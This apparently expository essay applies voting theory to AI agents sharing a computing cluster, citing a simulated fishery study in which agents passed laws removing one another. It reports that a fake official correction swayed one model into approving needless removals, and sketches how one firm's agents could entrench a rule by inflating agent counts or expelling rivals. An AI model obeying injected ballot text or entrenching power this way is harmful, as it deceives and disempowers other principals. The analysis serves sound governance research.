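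The Claude agents in Emergence World approved 98 per cent of proposals. If nine agents each independently approved proposals at that rate, a five-vote rule would pass practically all of them and an eight-vote rule would pass about 98.7 per cent. Even a unanimity rule would stop only about one in six.

Similarity between voters also affects agents and people differently. In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, another chapter of their book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that similar people have low decision costs, because they can predict one another and so bargain less, and low external costs, because they have less to fear from one another's decisions. Nine copies of one model may predict one another perfectly while working for firms that want the same units of computing. Their similarity then lowers the decision cost but not the external cost, which is a reason to require more votes than a group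 of similar people would need.

### Harm to people who have no vote

Buchanan and Tullock's external cost falls on voters. Suppose the rules also do 30 units of harm to people without a vote, however large a majority is required. Every total then rises by 30, from 29.1 to 59.1 at six votes and from 29.4 to 59.4 at seven, so six remains the best number.

Requiring a majority of the agents, however large, cannot prevent this kind of harm. In the cluster, the rule that lets agents borrow against next month's computing would pass whether it needed five votes or nine, and the three firms would lose the same capacity.

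This result assumes that the harm does not depend on *k*, which is sometimes false. If a few agents happen to oppose the proposals that hurt outsiders, requiring a larger majority blocks more of those proposals. If the harm were 40(1 − *k*/9) instead of a constant 30, the best *k* would move from six to eight. But when an existing rule causes the harm, requiring more votes makes it harder to repeal. In both cases outsiders depend on how agents with other concerns happen to vote, so to be protected they need their own power to consent or refuse.

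### The case for simple majority

A member is disappointed when a rule it supports fails or a rule it opposes passes. Rae looked for the size of majority that makes these disappointments rarest. Taylor (1969) proved in *Proof of a theorem on majority rule* that only a simple majority does this, if members vote independently and do not know what they will want in future. Rae also assumed that each member is equally likely to vote either way.

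The reason is easy to see with nine voters. If one voter's choice settles the outcome, that voter gets what it wants. If the other eight have already settled it, the voter gets what it wants half the time, by luck. Its choice settles the outcome when exactly *k* − 1 of the others vote yes, so

chance of getting its way = ½ + ½ × (chance that exactly *k* − 1 of the other eight vote yes)

With nine voters, each voter gets its way most often when five votes are required, 63.7 per cent of the time. Its own vote then decides the outcome if the other eight split four against four, which is their most likely split. A voter gets its way 60.9 per cent of the time if six votes are required, 55.5 per cent if seven are, and 50.2 per cent if all nine are, which is hardly better than a coin toss.

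Many agents share a model or an owner, so their votes break the assumption of independence, but simple majority still has an advantage. Nakada, Nitzan and Ui (2025) explain in *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* that it gives voters the highest average chance of getting their way under any pattern of votes, even when yes and no are not equally likely. The larger side wins each time, so more voters are satisfied than disappointed. In their example, a group of nine raises its requirement from five votes to six. This changes the outcome only when five members are in favour and four against, and the rule then satisfies four people instead of five.

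But a high average can hide a voter who almost always loses. Suppose firm A's five agents vote as one, and what B and C want is unrelated to what A wants. Under simple majority, A always gets its way, while B and C each get theirs half the time. The average over the nine agents is 78 per cent, higher than the 64 per cent for independent voters, because A has the most agents and always wins. The theorem guarantees every voter an equal benefit only if the voters' positions are interchangeable, and those of the cluster's firms are not.

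Independent voters also have a reason to form blocs. Rae calculated that in a committee of five, where three votes carry a motion, each member gets its way 11 times in 16. If three members agree to vote together for whatever most of them prefer, each of the three gets its way 12 times in 16. People have to negotiate such a pact and trust one another to keep it, whereas a firm can give all its agents the same instruction.

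Rae's result also depends on his assumptions that every issue matters equally to everyone and that getting an unwanted rule is as bad as missing a wanted one. Buchanan and Tullock, in *Simple Majority Voting*, thought it more plausible that preferences differ in strength. The cluster supports their view, because a new queue order may save A a few minutes but make C lose a contract.

Malyshev (2019), in *Optimal majority threshold in a stochastic environment*, shows how unequal stakes change the answer. Let *G* be the average gain of those who benefit from a proposal and *L* the average loss of those who suffer. If *y* of the *n* voters benefit, the proposal does more good than harm when

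*yG* > (*n* − *y*)*L*

Rearranging gives the share of voters that should have to support it:

*y*/*n* > *L*/(*G* + *L*)

When gains and losses are the same size, the threshold is one half, as in Rae's theorem. When losers lose twice as much as winners gain, it is two thirds. Among nine voters, the gains of six would then only equal the losses of the other three, so a rule should need seven votes.

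Malyshev's formula is convenient because a group can estimate *G* and *L* from past or simulated proposals. It leaves out the time and effort of reaching a decision, and it assumes that voters' gains and losses are independent draws from one distribution. It also assumes that each vote correctly shows whether the voter benefits. If an agent votes yes on a proposal that harms its owner, the formula counts the owner as benefiting.

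### Hold-outs, bad rules and deadlock

If agents can negotiate with little effort, the calculation favours unanimity or something close to it. The traditional objection is that someone will hold out for payment. Suppose a proposal gives seven owners 4 units each and costs two others 5 each, for a net gain of 18. Under unanimity, the seven can pay each loser 5 units and keep the rest. But if one loser accepts 5, the other could demand up to 23 before the proposal stopped being worthwhile to the seven.

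In *The Costs of Decision-Making*, Buchanan and Tullock recommend requiring less than unanimity. Their example is a zoning rule that lets the owners of a fifth of the nearby properties block a change of land use. Four fifths must consent, and a stubborn owner who refuses a reasonable offer may not find enough allies to block the change.

The same remedy can leave people underpaid. If the proposal needed only eight votes, the seven owners would have to win over just one of the two losers. Each loser would rather accept 1 unit than lose 5 with no payment because the other accepted first. The price of a vote could therefore fall far below the harm, and the owner whose vote was not needed would get nothing. Moving from nine votes to eight removes the owners' power to extort, but also part of their power to insist on fair compensation.

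Compensation is also Buchanan and Tullock's answer to the complaint that unanimity blocks useful change. *The Rule of Unanimity* uses the example of a factory whose smoke dirties the neighbourhood. If clean air is worth more to the residents than the filters cost, they can pay for the filters through a tax, and everyone gains. Buchanan and Tullock conclude that removing the smoke would not be a real improvement if no payment could win everyone's consent, even with free bargaining. Agents could apply this test quickly in the cluster, where they can compensate one another in units of computing if their firms have authorised this.

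The test works badly when the starting point is unfair. If A had begun with 50 of the cluster's 100 units, B and C would have to give A something in return for any of them. Buchanan and Tullock accept in *The Range and Extent of Collective Action* that unanimity fails for pure redistribution, since those who would lose have no reason to agree. Rae saw the same weakness in a council of three chambers that could act only if each chamber agreed by a two-thirds majority. He called this "a fine hedge against doctrinal error", provided the existing doctrine was entirely correct.

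According to the foreword to Buchanan and Tullock's book, some early reviewers called its emphasis on unanimity conservative. The foreword defends the book by citing the many studies it inspired of alternatives to ordinary majority voting. The book did have that influence, but this does not answer the reviewers' criticism. A group that starts with an unfair rule needs either a smaller majority to repeal it or an expiry date that forces a new vote.

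A group may also deadlock, even when every member would gain from agreeing. Buchanan and Tullock expect rational bargainers to agree eventually, since the gains remain available until they do, though they admit that the effort of bargaining may outweigh the gains. The agents that timed out while choosing a number are a reason to be less confident that language models will agree.

One remedy is to lower the requirement after a deadline. *L-MAD* (2026), a study of agents that debate legal questions, requires unanimity at first and accepts a two-thirds majority when the permitted number of turns runs out. This suits agents that share a goal, but where interests conflict, six voters out of nine can refuse every compromise until the deadline and then pass the rule they want. If the old rule stays in force at the deadline instead, voters who prefer it can block a change by waiting. The fallback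 therefore needs as much thought as the size of the majority.

Buchanan and Tullock's other remedy is to involve fewer voters by giving each decision to the smallest group that bears most of its effects. If only B and C use one part of the cluster, those two can agree on its maintenance hours without giving A a chance to hold out.

### Choosing a majority for each kind of rule

A group can require near-unanimity where a voter could lose established rights, and a smaller majority for routine business. Buchanan and Tullock add that a smaller majority is safer when a rule has to treat everyone alike. The cluster's guaranteed minimum also makes a smaller majority safer, because a firm with 33 units a day can lose only about 8 of them in a vote. The firms can therefore let agents adjust quotas with fewer votes than they would require if a firm could lose all 33.

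The firms could set the majority for each class of rule as follows:

1. **Count separate interests.** The calculation for nine voters assumes nine owners. With A's five agents voting together, a six-vote rule lets A choose between B and C as a partner. A seven-vote rule makes B the only useful partner, so C loses its influence although the majority has grown. One vote per firm avoids this and leaves a choice between two votes and three.
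2. **Estimate the external cost.** The firms can run typical proposals in a simulated cluster and record, for each possible majority, how much the voters on the losing side would lose. Malyshev's formula gives a quick check on the result.
3. **Estimate the decision cost.** The firms' actual agents can negotiate the same proposals under each majority, with real conflicts of interest. The cost includes computing time, delay and the value of good agreements that they fail to reach.
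4. **Vary the estimates.** If the best number stays the same when each cost is halved or doubled, the firms can adopt it. If it moves, they should compare what each mistake would cost.

In the invented example with nine owners, suppose the external cost could be half or twice the original estimate:

| Votes required | Total if harm is half the estimate | Total at the estimate | Total if harm is double |
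|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | **22.4** | 32.3 | 52.0 |
| 6 | 23.6 | **29.1** | 40.2 |
| 7 | 27.0 | 29.4 | **34.4** |
| 8 | 32.6 | 33.2 | 34.5 |

The best number moves from five to seven. Six is best if the estimate is right, but it is 5.8 units above the best choice if the harm is double the estimate. Seven is never more than 4.6 units above the best choice. Voters should choose six if they trust their estimate and seven otherwise.

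The calculation can also give a threshold below half the votes when little is at stake. Such a threshold would not work for a queue order, because two groups of four could pass different orders on the same day. It can work for decisions that do not exclude one another. Rae gives the example of the US Supreme Court, where any four of the nine justices can require the court to take a case. Similarly, a minority in the cluster could be allowed to demand a review of a rule, but not to change it.

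For the three firms, two votes are probably enough to set queue order and make daily changes to quotas, since the guaranteed minimum limits the damage and the next vote can reverse it. Lowering that minimum should require all three votes. Bargaining among so few parties is manageable, and without a veto C could lose the protection that makes two votes acceptable for the other decisions. Changing these majorities later is a separate problem, because whoever controls the amendment rule can undo every other choice.

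The firms should compare their forecasts before they agree on any of these numbers. Nakada and colleagues describe a group in which supporters and opponents of a change each believe that more than two thirds of voters are on their side. Both camps welcome a two-thirds rule, even though one of them will lose the vote.

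## How agents vote when a rule may hurt them

A voter's expectations about its own position affect which rules it supports, as well as how large a majority it wants to require. If firm C expects to lose from a rule about shutdowns, its agent has reason to vote against it, even if the rule works well for the rest of the cluster. If no firm can tell who will lose, all three have reason to choose the rule that does the least damage.

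### The veil of uncertainty

Voters are behind a veil of uncertainty when they cannot foresee how a lasting rule will affect them. The veil does not require them to be generous. In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, Buchanan and Tullock compare these voters to players who discuss the rules of a game before they know which rule will help them.

Suppose the computing cluster sometimes overheats and has to shed work. The three firms could share the loss by giving up 12 units each. Alternatively, the firm with the longest queue could stop working, which costs it 30 units if it stops for one day and 60 if it stops for two. The table gives a firm's expected loss per shutdown, depending on how likely it is to have the longest queue:

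| Rule | One chance in three | One in ten (A or B) | Eight in ten (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms share the loss | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Longest queue stops for one day | 10 | 3 | 24 |
| Longest queue stops for two days | 20 | 6 | 48 |

If all three firms are equally likely to have the longest queue, they all prefer the one-day stop, which also wastes the least computing overall. Once they know that C usually has the longest queue, they no longer agree. A and B would even choose the two-day stop over sharing the loss, although the two-day stop wastes the most computing of the three rules.

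Buchanan and Tullock argue that a self-interested voter will back a rule designed to favour it only if it can predict which issues will come up and how the best general rule would settle some of them. It must also dislike some of those outcomes and know of another rule that would improve them. It must gain more from that rule on these issues than it loses on all others, and everyone else must agree to the rule. Buchanan and Tullock think voters can often make the predictions, so their argument relies on the last two requirements. But they require everyone's agreement because they assume that rules need unanimous approval. Where two firms out of three can pass a rule, A and B don't need C's agreement, and only their uncertainty about the future protects C.

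Agents may not agree unanimously on a rule even when they are uncertain how it will affect them. Econlib's *Rules for Non-Radicals*, a discussion of Brennan and Buchanan's book *The Reason of Rules*, accepts that this uncertainty makes agreement much easier but leaves open whether it makes unanimity realistic.

### Rawls's veil of ignorance

The philosopher John Rawls proposed a similar idea, the veil of ignorance, in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). In this thought experiment, people choose the principles for their society's basic institutions knowing general facts about economics and psychology but not their own class, race, gender, talents, generation, religion or idea of a good life (*Justice After Identity*, 2026). Liberty Fund's *Liberty Matters* (2013) says the veil is meant to stop people from rigging the rules in their own interest, and notes that Buchanan relied on uncertainty about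 future circumstances instead of a formal veil.

Buchanan's veil, unlike Rawls's imaginary one, relies on uncertainty that people really have. An article on Econlib illustrates this with Buchanan's standard example, liability for accidents. People know a lot about themselves, but few know whether they will cause an accident or suffer one, so they can agree on a liability rule without pretending to be anyone else.

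The two approaches can also favour different rules. A principle associated with Rawls is to judge an arrangement by how well its worst-off member does. By that standard the firms should share the loss from a shutdown, because no firm then loses more than 12 units. Voters who weigh average losses would choose the one-day stop. Averages are a reasonable guide if shutdowns are frequent and the bad days even out, but a poor one for a loss that happens once and cannot be recovered, such as a firm's permanent exclusion from the cluster.

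### What agents know about themselves

An agent usually knows whom it works for, because its instructions say so. It may also have months of records of its owner's jobs and be able to produce a forecast in seconds, so it may be fairly sure how a rule will affect its owner even when a human committee would have to guess. Agents can be more certain still when rules change often, because a firm can predict its workload for next week much better than for the next five years. If agents can change the rules every week, they have little reason to vote as if they might end up in anyone's place.

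If the cluster had nine identical copies of one model vote before assigning them to firms, no copy could know which firm it would serve. But firm C would still know its own interests, and if it could write its agent's instructions before the vote, those interests could influence the vote again. Without such instructions, the agents would act as an impartial committee and would no longer represent anyone. That might suit the choice of a queue order, but firms are unlikely to accept it for dividing the units they pay for.

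*Justice After Identity* argues that language models have one advantage in Rawls's exercise because they have no single human life to set aside. A wealthy person reasoning behind the veil still has a lifetime's experience of wealth. The paper adds that a model still has a cultural location and may know descriptions of suffering without understanding it as lived experience. For an agent at work, the owner named in its instructions may matter more than either point.

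*Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) cites earlier findings that agents favour their own group when they allocate something, even if the group labels are arbitrary. In the paper's own experiments, agents did not move to a richer group on their own initiative, even when moving was free, but many agents on weaker models moved when the richer group invited them. This is a problem for Buchanan and Tullock, who expect movement between groups to stop coalitions from becoming permanent.

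Agents may also neglect their own interests. Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models to divide goods fairly, sometimes as an outsider and sometimes as one of the recipients. The models' answers changed when they were recipients, sometimes to favour themselves and sometimes to give up benefits for someone else. People's answers to the same problems did not change significantly. The models date from 2024, so the results may not apply to current ones, but an agent that votes against its own interests also votes against those of the principal it represents.

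One way to create real uncertainty is to hold the vote before anyone has a role. *Justice in the Shadow of Self-Interest* describes an experiment in which people were going to decode one, two or four sheets. Before learning how many, they divided 105 Polish złoty among three imaginary people who had decoded one, two and four sheets. Of the 72 participants, 42 divided the money in proportion to the work, giving 15, 30 and 60 złoty. The other 30 chose differently, so people who don't know their own position can still disagree about what is fair. The answers didn't affect anyone's pay, so the experiment tested opinions more than votes.

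### Lawmaking in a fishery

The most direct evidence of how agents vote on harmful rules comes from the simulated fishery in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, which Gregory Rehm of Meta published in September 2026. Rehm calls the system GovSim-SelfGovern. Five agents share a lake for up to 12 rounds. After each round the remaining fish double, up to the lake's capacity:

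next stock = the smaller of capacity and 2 × (stock − total catch)

A full lake can therefore supply half its capacity every round and refill. Each agent needs 7 fish a round, so the group needs 35. An agent that catches too few draws on its savings, and if those run out, it starves and leaves the game for good. Rehm tested three levels of scarcity:

| Level | Lowest capacity | Sustainable catch per round | Needed per round |
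|---|---|---|---|
| Abundance | 100 | 50 | 35 |
| Duress | 65 | 32.5 | 35 |
| Fatal scarcity | 56 | 28 | 35 |

The lake starts at 100 in all three. Under duress, agents that save the early surplus have just enough to cover the later shortage. Under fatal scarcity, the lake eventually supports only four agents.

The agents write their laws as short Python programs, and each can propose one per round. A law can limit catches, impose fines, move savings between agents or remove an agent from the group by setting its status to inactive. If the checking program rejects a law, for example because it creates resources from nothing, the author has two chances to fix it. Voters see a one-sentence summary and a list of the law's immediate effects, but not its code. A law needs a majority to pass and then runs every round until the agents repeal it.

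Rehm used eight models from four developers, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 Mini and Mistral Large 3. Each model played five times under each set of conditions, with the same model controlling all five agents, for a total of 40 runs per condition. The main measure was the share of runs that lasted 12 rounds without anyone starving:

| Level | Without lawmaking | With lawmaking |
|---|---|---|
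| Abundance | 52.5% | 75.0% |
| Duress | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| Fatal scarcity | 0.0% | 2.5% |

An agent removed by law does not count as having starved. A group that expels four of its five members can therefore count as a success.

Under abundance, the number of successful runs rose from 21 without lawmaking to 30 with it. Rehm compared each run with a matching run without lawmaking. In 12 pairs only the group with laws succeeded, and in 3 pairs only the group without them did. If lawmaking made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur 3.5 per cent of the time (*p* = .035). But Rehm made six such comparisons, which raises the chance that at least one appears significant by chance. Correcting for this raises *p* to .211, well above the usual limit of .05.

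The benefit of self-rule under abundance is therefore plausible but unproven. It also varied between models. Groups of Claude Haiku 4.5 agents rose from zero successes in five runs to four successes, which accounts for nearly half the overall gain, while groups of Mistral Small 4 agents fell from three successes to one. Across all models combined, lawmaking did not significantly improve survival under duress or fatal scarcity.

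### Removal laws that failed at the vote

The groups voted on 2,171 proposals in these runs and passed about a quarter of them:

| Type of law | Share of proposals | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on catches | 46.6% | 35.4% |
| Welfare payments | 29.5% | 23.4% |
| Removal, with the victim named on the ballot | 16.9% | 1.6% |
| Removal, with no victim named | 4.5% | 7.1% |

Across all the experiments, agents wrote 701 removal laws, and 689 of them used a general criterion, such as time spent in the group, instead of naming anyone. The checking program then worked out which agents currently met the criterion and put their names on the ballot. An agent could therefore learn before the vote that it would be removed under a law it had written.

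This discovery changed how agents voted. Under fatal scarcity and without extended reasoning, agents supported removal laws they had written 66 per cent of the time when the ballot named only other agents, but 19 per cent of the time when it named them. They had drafted the laws behind something like a veil of uncertainty, not knowing whom the laws would remove until they saw the preview.

Self-interest does not explain all the rejections. Under fatal scarcity, agents supported a law 6 per cent of the time when it would remove them, but only 18 per cent of the time when it would spare them. Many of the laws were also drastic. Of the 118 that named victims, 91 would each have removed at least two agents, although a full lake could feed four of the five. Some groups had already depleted the lake and may have needed to remove more than one agent, but in other groups voting against the law may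 have been right.

Only one of those 91 laws passed, by three votes to two. It removed four of the five agents, including its author, and all three votes in favor came from agents it removed. The run in which it passed was also the only one of the 40 to finish without starvation. A comment in the code described a fair lottery, but the program sorted the agents by how long they had been in the group.

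Rehm then tried three changes to the fatal condition. When one agent could enact laws alone, every removal law passed, but only 15 per cent of runs avoided starvation, so voting was not the only obstacle. Extended reasoning before proposals and decisions raised the rate to 27.5 per cent, as did a shared reserve of 100 units.

The two rates were equal, but the outcomes were very different. With extended reasoning, all 11 successful groups had removed members. Runs that ended with any survivors had about two on average. With the reserve, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five agents. Five agents fall 7 fish short each round when the lake is at its lowest, so the reserve's 100 units could cover the shortage for 14 rounds, which is longer than the game. Removal laws fell from 23 per cent of proposals to 6 per cent.

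The agents still had to pass a law to distribute the reserve, and not all of them used it well. Only three of the eight models ever succeeded. They had 11 successes in total, including all five runs of Qwen 3.5 Flash.

### What changes when the ballot names a loser

Laws that removed agents passed more often in the game when they named nobody, but those laws may have been better in other ways. To test this, Rehm took one law from an earlier run and changed only a few details. When the fish stock falls below a threshold, the law cuts catches to the minimum needed for survival and removes any agent that cannot meet that minimum. If the threshold is above the current stock, the law removes an agent at once and the ballot names that agent. If the threshold is ten fish, the law does nothing yet and the ballot lists no effects.

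Models voted for the law on 8 per cent of ballots when it named the victim and on 55 per cent when it deferred the removal. These are shares of individual ballots, although Rehm describes them as the rates at which the law passes. If five agents voted independently at these rates, a majority would approve the named version about 0.5 per cent of the time and the deferred version 59 per cent of the time. Agents that share a model are unlikely to vote independently. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, approved the deferred version on all 60 ballots and the named version on none.

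The two versions differ both in timing and in whether they name anyone, so Rehm ran a second experiment to separate these effects:

| Ballots in favour | Victim not named | Victim named |
|---|---|---|
| Removal now | 15.0% | 9.3% |
| Removal if the stock falls later | 55.0% | 33.0% |

Deferring a removal made more difference than leaving out the victim's name, but a deferred removal might never happen. Across all the games, groups enacted 66 removal laws that named nobody, and only 24 were followed by a removal, compared with 28 of the 31 laws that named a victim. Voters may therefore have had a good reason to object less to a deferred removal, and the experiment does not show how much of the effect comes from this lower risk. Testing a law with a fixed future date for the removal would help separate the effect of delay from the effect of uncertainty about whether the removal will happen.

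Naming the agent that a law would remove lowered approval much more when that agent was the voter. For deferred removals, naming the voter lowered approval from 54 to 15 per cent, while naming another agent lowered it from 56 to 51 per cent. When the ballot named nobody, agents supported a law that would remove themselves about as often as one that would remove someone else, which is the impartiality that the veil of uncertainty is supposed to produce.

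Agents were also more willing to accept a harsh law when its effect was deferred. Rehm paired each removal law with a harmless version that raised the selected agent's catch limit instead of removing it. The removal version received 52 percentage points less support than the harmless one when the ballot named the agent, but only 8 points less when the effect was deferred. Under fatal scarcity, voters supported the deferred removal slightly more often than the harmless version.

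One group in the fishery unanimously passed a law after a preview listed all five agents as active. Two rounds later, the law removed four of them, but the run counted as a success because nobody had starved.

Voters are more impartial when they don't know who will lose from a rule, but hiding this can also hide how much somebody will lose. A voter behind Buchanan and Tullock's veil doesn't know its own position but still weighs the harm it could suffer in each possible position. A voter has less reason to weigh that harm if the ballot doesn't mention future removals.

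### Why showing the code did not help

Ignorance of the law's contents does not explain the result. Even the one-sentence summary stated that the law could remove agents, and two thirds of voters on deferred ballots mentioned this when explaining their vote. When Rehm replaced the summary with the full code, 80 per cent mentioned it. Approval of the deferred law fell from 74 to 35 per cent, but approval of the named law also fell, from 12 to 4 per cent.

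The code also halved support for the harmless version with immediate effects, from 80 to 40 per cent. Reading code seems to have made the models more reluctant to approve any law, but not much better at telling a deferred harm from no harm. GPT-5.4 Nano mentioned the removal in 95 per cent of its explanations and never voted for a law after mentioning it, whereas every Claude Haiku 4.5 voter that mentioned the removal voted in favour.

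Stating the consequence plainly had a larger effect. When the ballot said that the rule would remove a particular agent if the stock fell to ten or below, approval dropped from 55 to 33 per cent. This drop closed less than half the gap between the deferred and named versions.

### How a short note changes votes

In a separate experiment, Rehm kept a simple removal law fixed and added different notes at the start of the voter's instructions. These are the shares of ballots in favour of the removal, averaged over the three levels of scarcity except in the last column:

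| Note | Removing a peer | Removing the voter | Removing the voter, fatal scarcity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.0% | 15.0% | 33.8% |
| Duty to the community | 56.2% | 51.2% | 91.2% |
| Self-interest | 62.9% | 0.8% | 2.5% |
| The removed agent will not survive | 39.6% | 7.9% | 22.5% |
| Removal requires due process | 22.5% | 5.0% | 13.8% |

The same agents accepted their own removal nine times out of ten with one note and almost never with another. Each note is a paragraph of about four sentences, though Rehm attributes the difference to "a single sentence of framing" in the summary. The note on duty also calls support for necessary removals a virtue and promises that the community's survival will reward sacrifice. Rehm acknowledges that this note's effect is an upper limit on what framing can do, since it combines an attitude with an endorsement and a promise.

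Support for removing a peer fell more with the due-process note than with the warning that the peer would die. Rehm takes this as evidence that procedure influences the models' votes more than harm does. The comparison is uneven, however, because the note allowed removal only after a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning. The proposed law met none of these conditions, so a vote against it followed the rules. The more worrying result is that 22.5 per cent of ballots still approved the removal of a peer. A written condition on removals therefore needs a program that blocks laws which fail to meet it.

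Asking agents about their moral concerns would not have predicted their votes. With every note, agents reported a morally relevant cost on more than 90 per cent of ballots, including ballots that approved the law.

False information can sway votes even more than framing. In a small additional test, Rehm searched for a message that would persuade Qwen 3.5 Flash to approve a needless removal when fish were plentiful. A fake official correction worked. It claimed that fish were fatally scarce and that the victim had consented and would receive support afterwards. Approval rose from 3 of 40 ballots to 37. The test covered only one model and used a message chosen for its effect, but it gives the cluster's firms a good reason to control who can add text to a ballot.

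### Why agents proposed removals but not punishment

Agents in the fishery often proposed removing one another. In *Internal vs. External*, the agents that wrote their own rules produced none that made them pay to punish one another. The two experiments offered agents different choices, so this difference is weak evidence of how willing agents are to be harsh.

In the fishery, removing a member reduced the demand for fish, and because a law carried out the removal, the remaining agents gave up nothing directly. The instructions for writing laws also listed each agent's active status among the things a law could change. In the public goods game, agents had to spend tokens to punish others, and expelling someone would not have saved anyone else from the Overseer's scheduled removals.

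The agents in *Internal vs. External* did not always choose lenient rules either. In one trading market, they adopted a rule that a trader with three consecutive warnings could be eliminated at the Overseer's next review.

The counts also differ because that study's table of rules leaves out failed proposals. Of the 531 laws enacted in the main fishery runs, only 13 (2.4 per cent) could remove a member. A researcher who saw only these laws might have concluded that the fishery's agents were reluctant to remove anyone. A fair comparison would require giving the agents in the public goods game an enforceable penalty that costs its supporters nothing, and recording failed proposals too.

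### Designing a vote on a harmful rule

Based on these results, the cluster's firms could **delay the effect** of a shutdown rule, for example by voting in January on a rule that starts in July. This helps only if the firms' positions are likely to change in the meantime. If C always runs the largest jobs, it can predict in January that a rule against large jobs will hurt it in July. Rehm tested laws that take effect only in a future crisis, but not laws with a fixed starting date.

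**Rotating roles** would create uncertainty more reliably. The firms could agree that one of them stops work at each shutdown, and draw the order at random after the vote. Each firm would then have a one in three chance of going first, whatever its workload, and each would stop once over three shutdowns. Rehm did not test rotation, and the experiment with the decoded sheets supports it only indirectly. Rotation is also less fair if a one-day stop delays A's small jobs but ruins a long calculation for C.

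**Full disclosure** should cover what a rule could do later as well as what it would do today. The checking program could simulate each proposal in a normal month, a month of heavy demand and a breakdown, then report the largest loss to any firm in each case. Leaving out the firm's name would preserve some impartiality. Rehm tested a ballot that gave the number of agents removed without naming them, but only for immediate removals, where 15 per cent of votes were in favour. The study did not test a deferred law with a ballot that stated the size of the harm but not the victim, which is the combination the cluster needs.

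With only three firms, leaving out a name may achieve little, because a rule that stops whichever firm has the largest jobs can only apply to C. The firms should then protect C directly, for instance by requiring its consent or compensating it for the lost units, instead of relying on uncertainty.

The evidence from the fishery most strongly supports **a shared reserve**, at least for models that can write a law to distribute it. If each firm contributed 4 of its 33 daily units for three days, the reserve would hold 36 units, enough to cover the shared loss from one shutdown. The firms would have less computing in ordinary weeks, and they would have to agree in advance on when agents could draw on it.

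Before an important vote, the firms could also test how much the wording affects their agents' votes. They could give copies of each agent several versions of the same proposal, with and without names, with a summary or the full code, and with immediate or deferred effects. If an agent's vote changes when only the wording does, its firm should decide the matter itself.

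## Stopping agents from locking in rules that favour them

A firm has reason to support a fair rule when it cannot foresee how the rule will affect it. But if it has a majority today and expects to lose it next month, it has an incentive to pass a rule in its own favour now and make that rule hard to repeal. Such entrenchment can protect people who have few votes, as the temperature ceiling does in Ghoroghi's office building, but it can also protect the gains of a former majority.

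Suppose the computing cluster has no guaranteed minimum shares, and any five of the nine agents can change any rule, including the amendment rule. Firm A's five agents vote to give A 60 of the 100 daily units, which leaves B and C with 40 between them. A now gets about 27 more units a day than it would under an equal division. If A expects to lose its majority in 30 days and the others then to repeal the rule, it can expect to gain about 800 units in total. If A can prevent the repeal, it gains about 9,700 units in the first year.

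A majority that expects to last gains much less from entrenching its rules, because it can defend them by voting. Entrenchment also makes the rules harder for the majority itself to change.

### Ways to make an advantage last

The most direct way for A to protect its 60 units is to raise the number of votes needed to change the rules. A rule change currently needs five votes, so five votes are enough to require seven for every later change.

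A could also control the agenda and keep a repeal off the ballot. Ruan and Zhang's AgentCity design, for example, requires at least five agents to sponsor a proposal, which keeps out nuisance proposals in a population of 50 to 1,000 agents. In the cluster, the same rule would stop B and C from proposing anything, because they have only four agents between them.

A can also register more agents of its own until it meets a seven-ninths majority alone. Or it can remove opponents. If A expelled C's agent and two of B's, it would hold five of the six remaining votes, which is more than seven-ninths. The fishery agents in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* could also pass laws that removed a member, and the wording of their instructions affected how readily they sacrificed one another. Firm A writes the instructions for its own five agents, so it might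 be able to make them more willing to expel others.

### How A's rule outlives its majority

Suppose A's agents pass two rules on the same day. One gives A 60 units, and the other raises the amendment majority from five votes to seven. Some months later, A has shut down two of its agents, while B and C have each added one. A now has three agents, B has four and C has two. All six agents of B and C want to repeal the 60-unit rule. They have twice as many votes as A, but repeal needs seven.

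Five votes were enough to create a rule that six votes cannot remove. One safeguard is to let a new threshold take effect only if at least that many votes support it. A would then need seven votes to set a threshold of seven, and it has only five. The 60-unit rule would still pass, but B and C could repeal it once they had five votes between them.

Another safeguard is an expiry clause, under which a rule lapses unless the agents renew it. Suppose every rule the agents make lapses after 90 days, and the cluster then returns to equal shares. B and C no longer need seven votes to end A's advantage, because it ends automatically unless the agents vote to renew it. While the higher threshold is in force, it also blocks A, whose five agents cannot supply the seven votes needed for renewal. A's agents can pass both rules again after both lapse, but only if they still have a majority.

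| Safeguard | Threshold after A's vote | What happens once A has three agents |
|---|---|---|
| None | Seven | The 60-unit rule stays, with six agents against it |
| New thresholds must meet themselves | Five | B and C repeal the 60-unit rule at once |
| Rules lapse after 90 days | Seven, for up to 90 days | The 60-unit rule ends within 90 days |
| Both | Five | B and C repeal the rule or let it lapse |

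With the expiry clause alone, A can keep its advantage for at most 90 days after losing its majority, which is worth about 2,400 units.

Both safeguards have gaps. If the new threshold is "seven votes", A can register two more agents, pass it with seven votes out of eleven and shut the extra agents down afterwards. Writing the threshold as a share of the voters makes this harder, because A would need nine extra agents instead of two, but copies of a program are easy to make. The safeguard therefore works only if the agents cannot change who votes.

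An expiry clause also needs protection. It offers no defence if five votes can repeal it or set a term of ten years. A could also renew its rule the day before it lost its majority, so the clause should allow renewal only near the end of the term. The fallback matters just as much. If the cluster returned to the previous division instead of equal shares, a firm that had done well under that division could bring it back by blocking every renewal.

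Rules that protect a minority also should not expire automatically. If C's guaranteed 25 units lapsed every 90 days, A and B could remove the guarantee by doing nothing. The firms should set expiry dates for rules the agents make, but keep the guaranteed minimum in force until all three firms agree to change it.

### Voting rules that survive a vote on themselves

Agents that can amend their voting rule will keep it only if too few of them want to replace it. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson (2004) worked out which voting rules meet this condition. In their model, a voting rule is a number *s*, and a proposed change passes if at least *s* of the *n* voters support it. Each voter has a probability *p* of favouring the next change, and *p* may differ between voters. Voters compare rules before they know what the next proposal will be, and each prefers the rule most likely to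 produce the outcome it favours.

A rule that requires *s* votes to make a change is self-stable if, for every alternative rule, fewer than *s* voters prefer the alternative. A group using a self-stable rule would therefore never vote to replace it.

One of the examples has ten voters. Four are cautious and favour only 1 per cent of changes, while six favour 99 per cent. The cautious voters would most like a threshold of eight votes, and the others would most like four. Everyone agrees that thresholds below four are too low and those above eight are too high, which leaves five candidates:

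| Votes required | Voters who can change it | Self-stable? |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | The four cautious voters, who can raise it | No |
| 5 | The other six, who can lower it | No |
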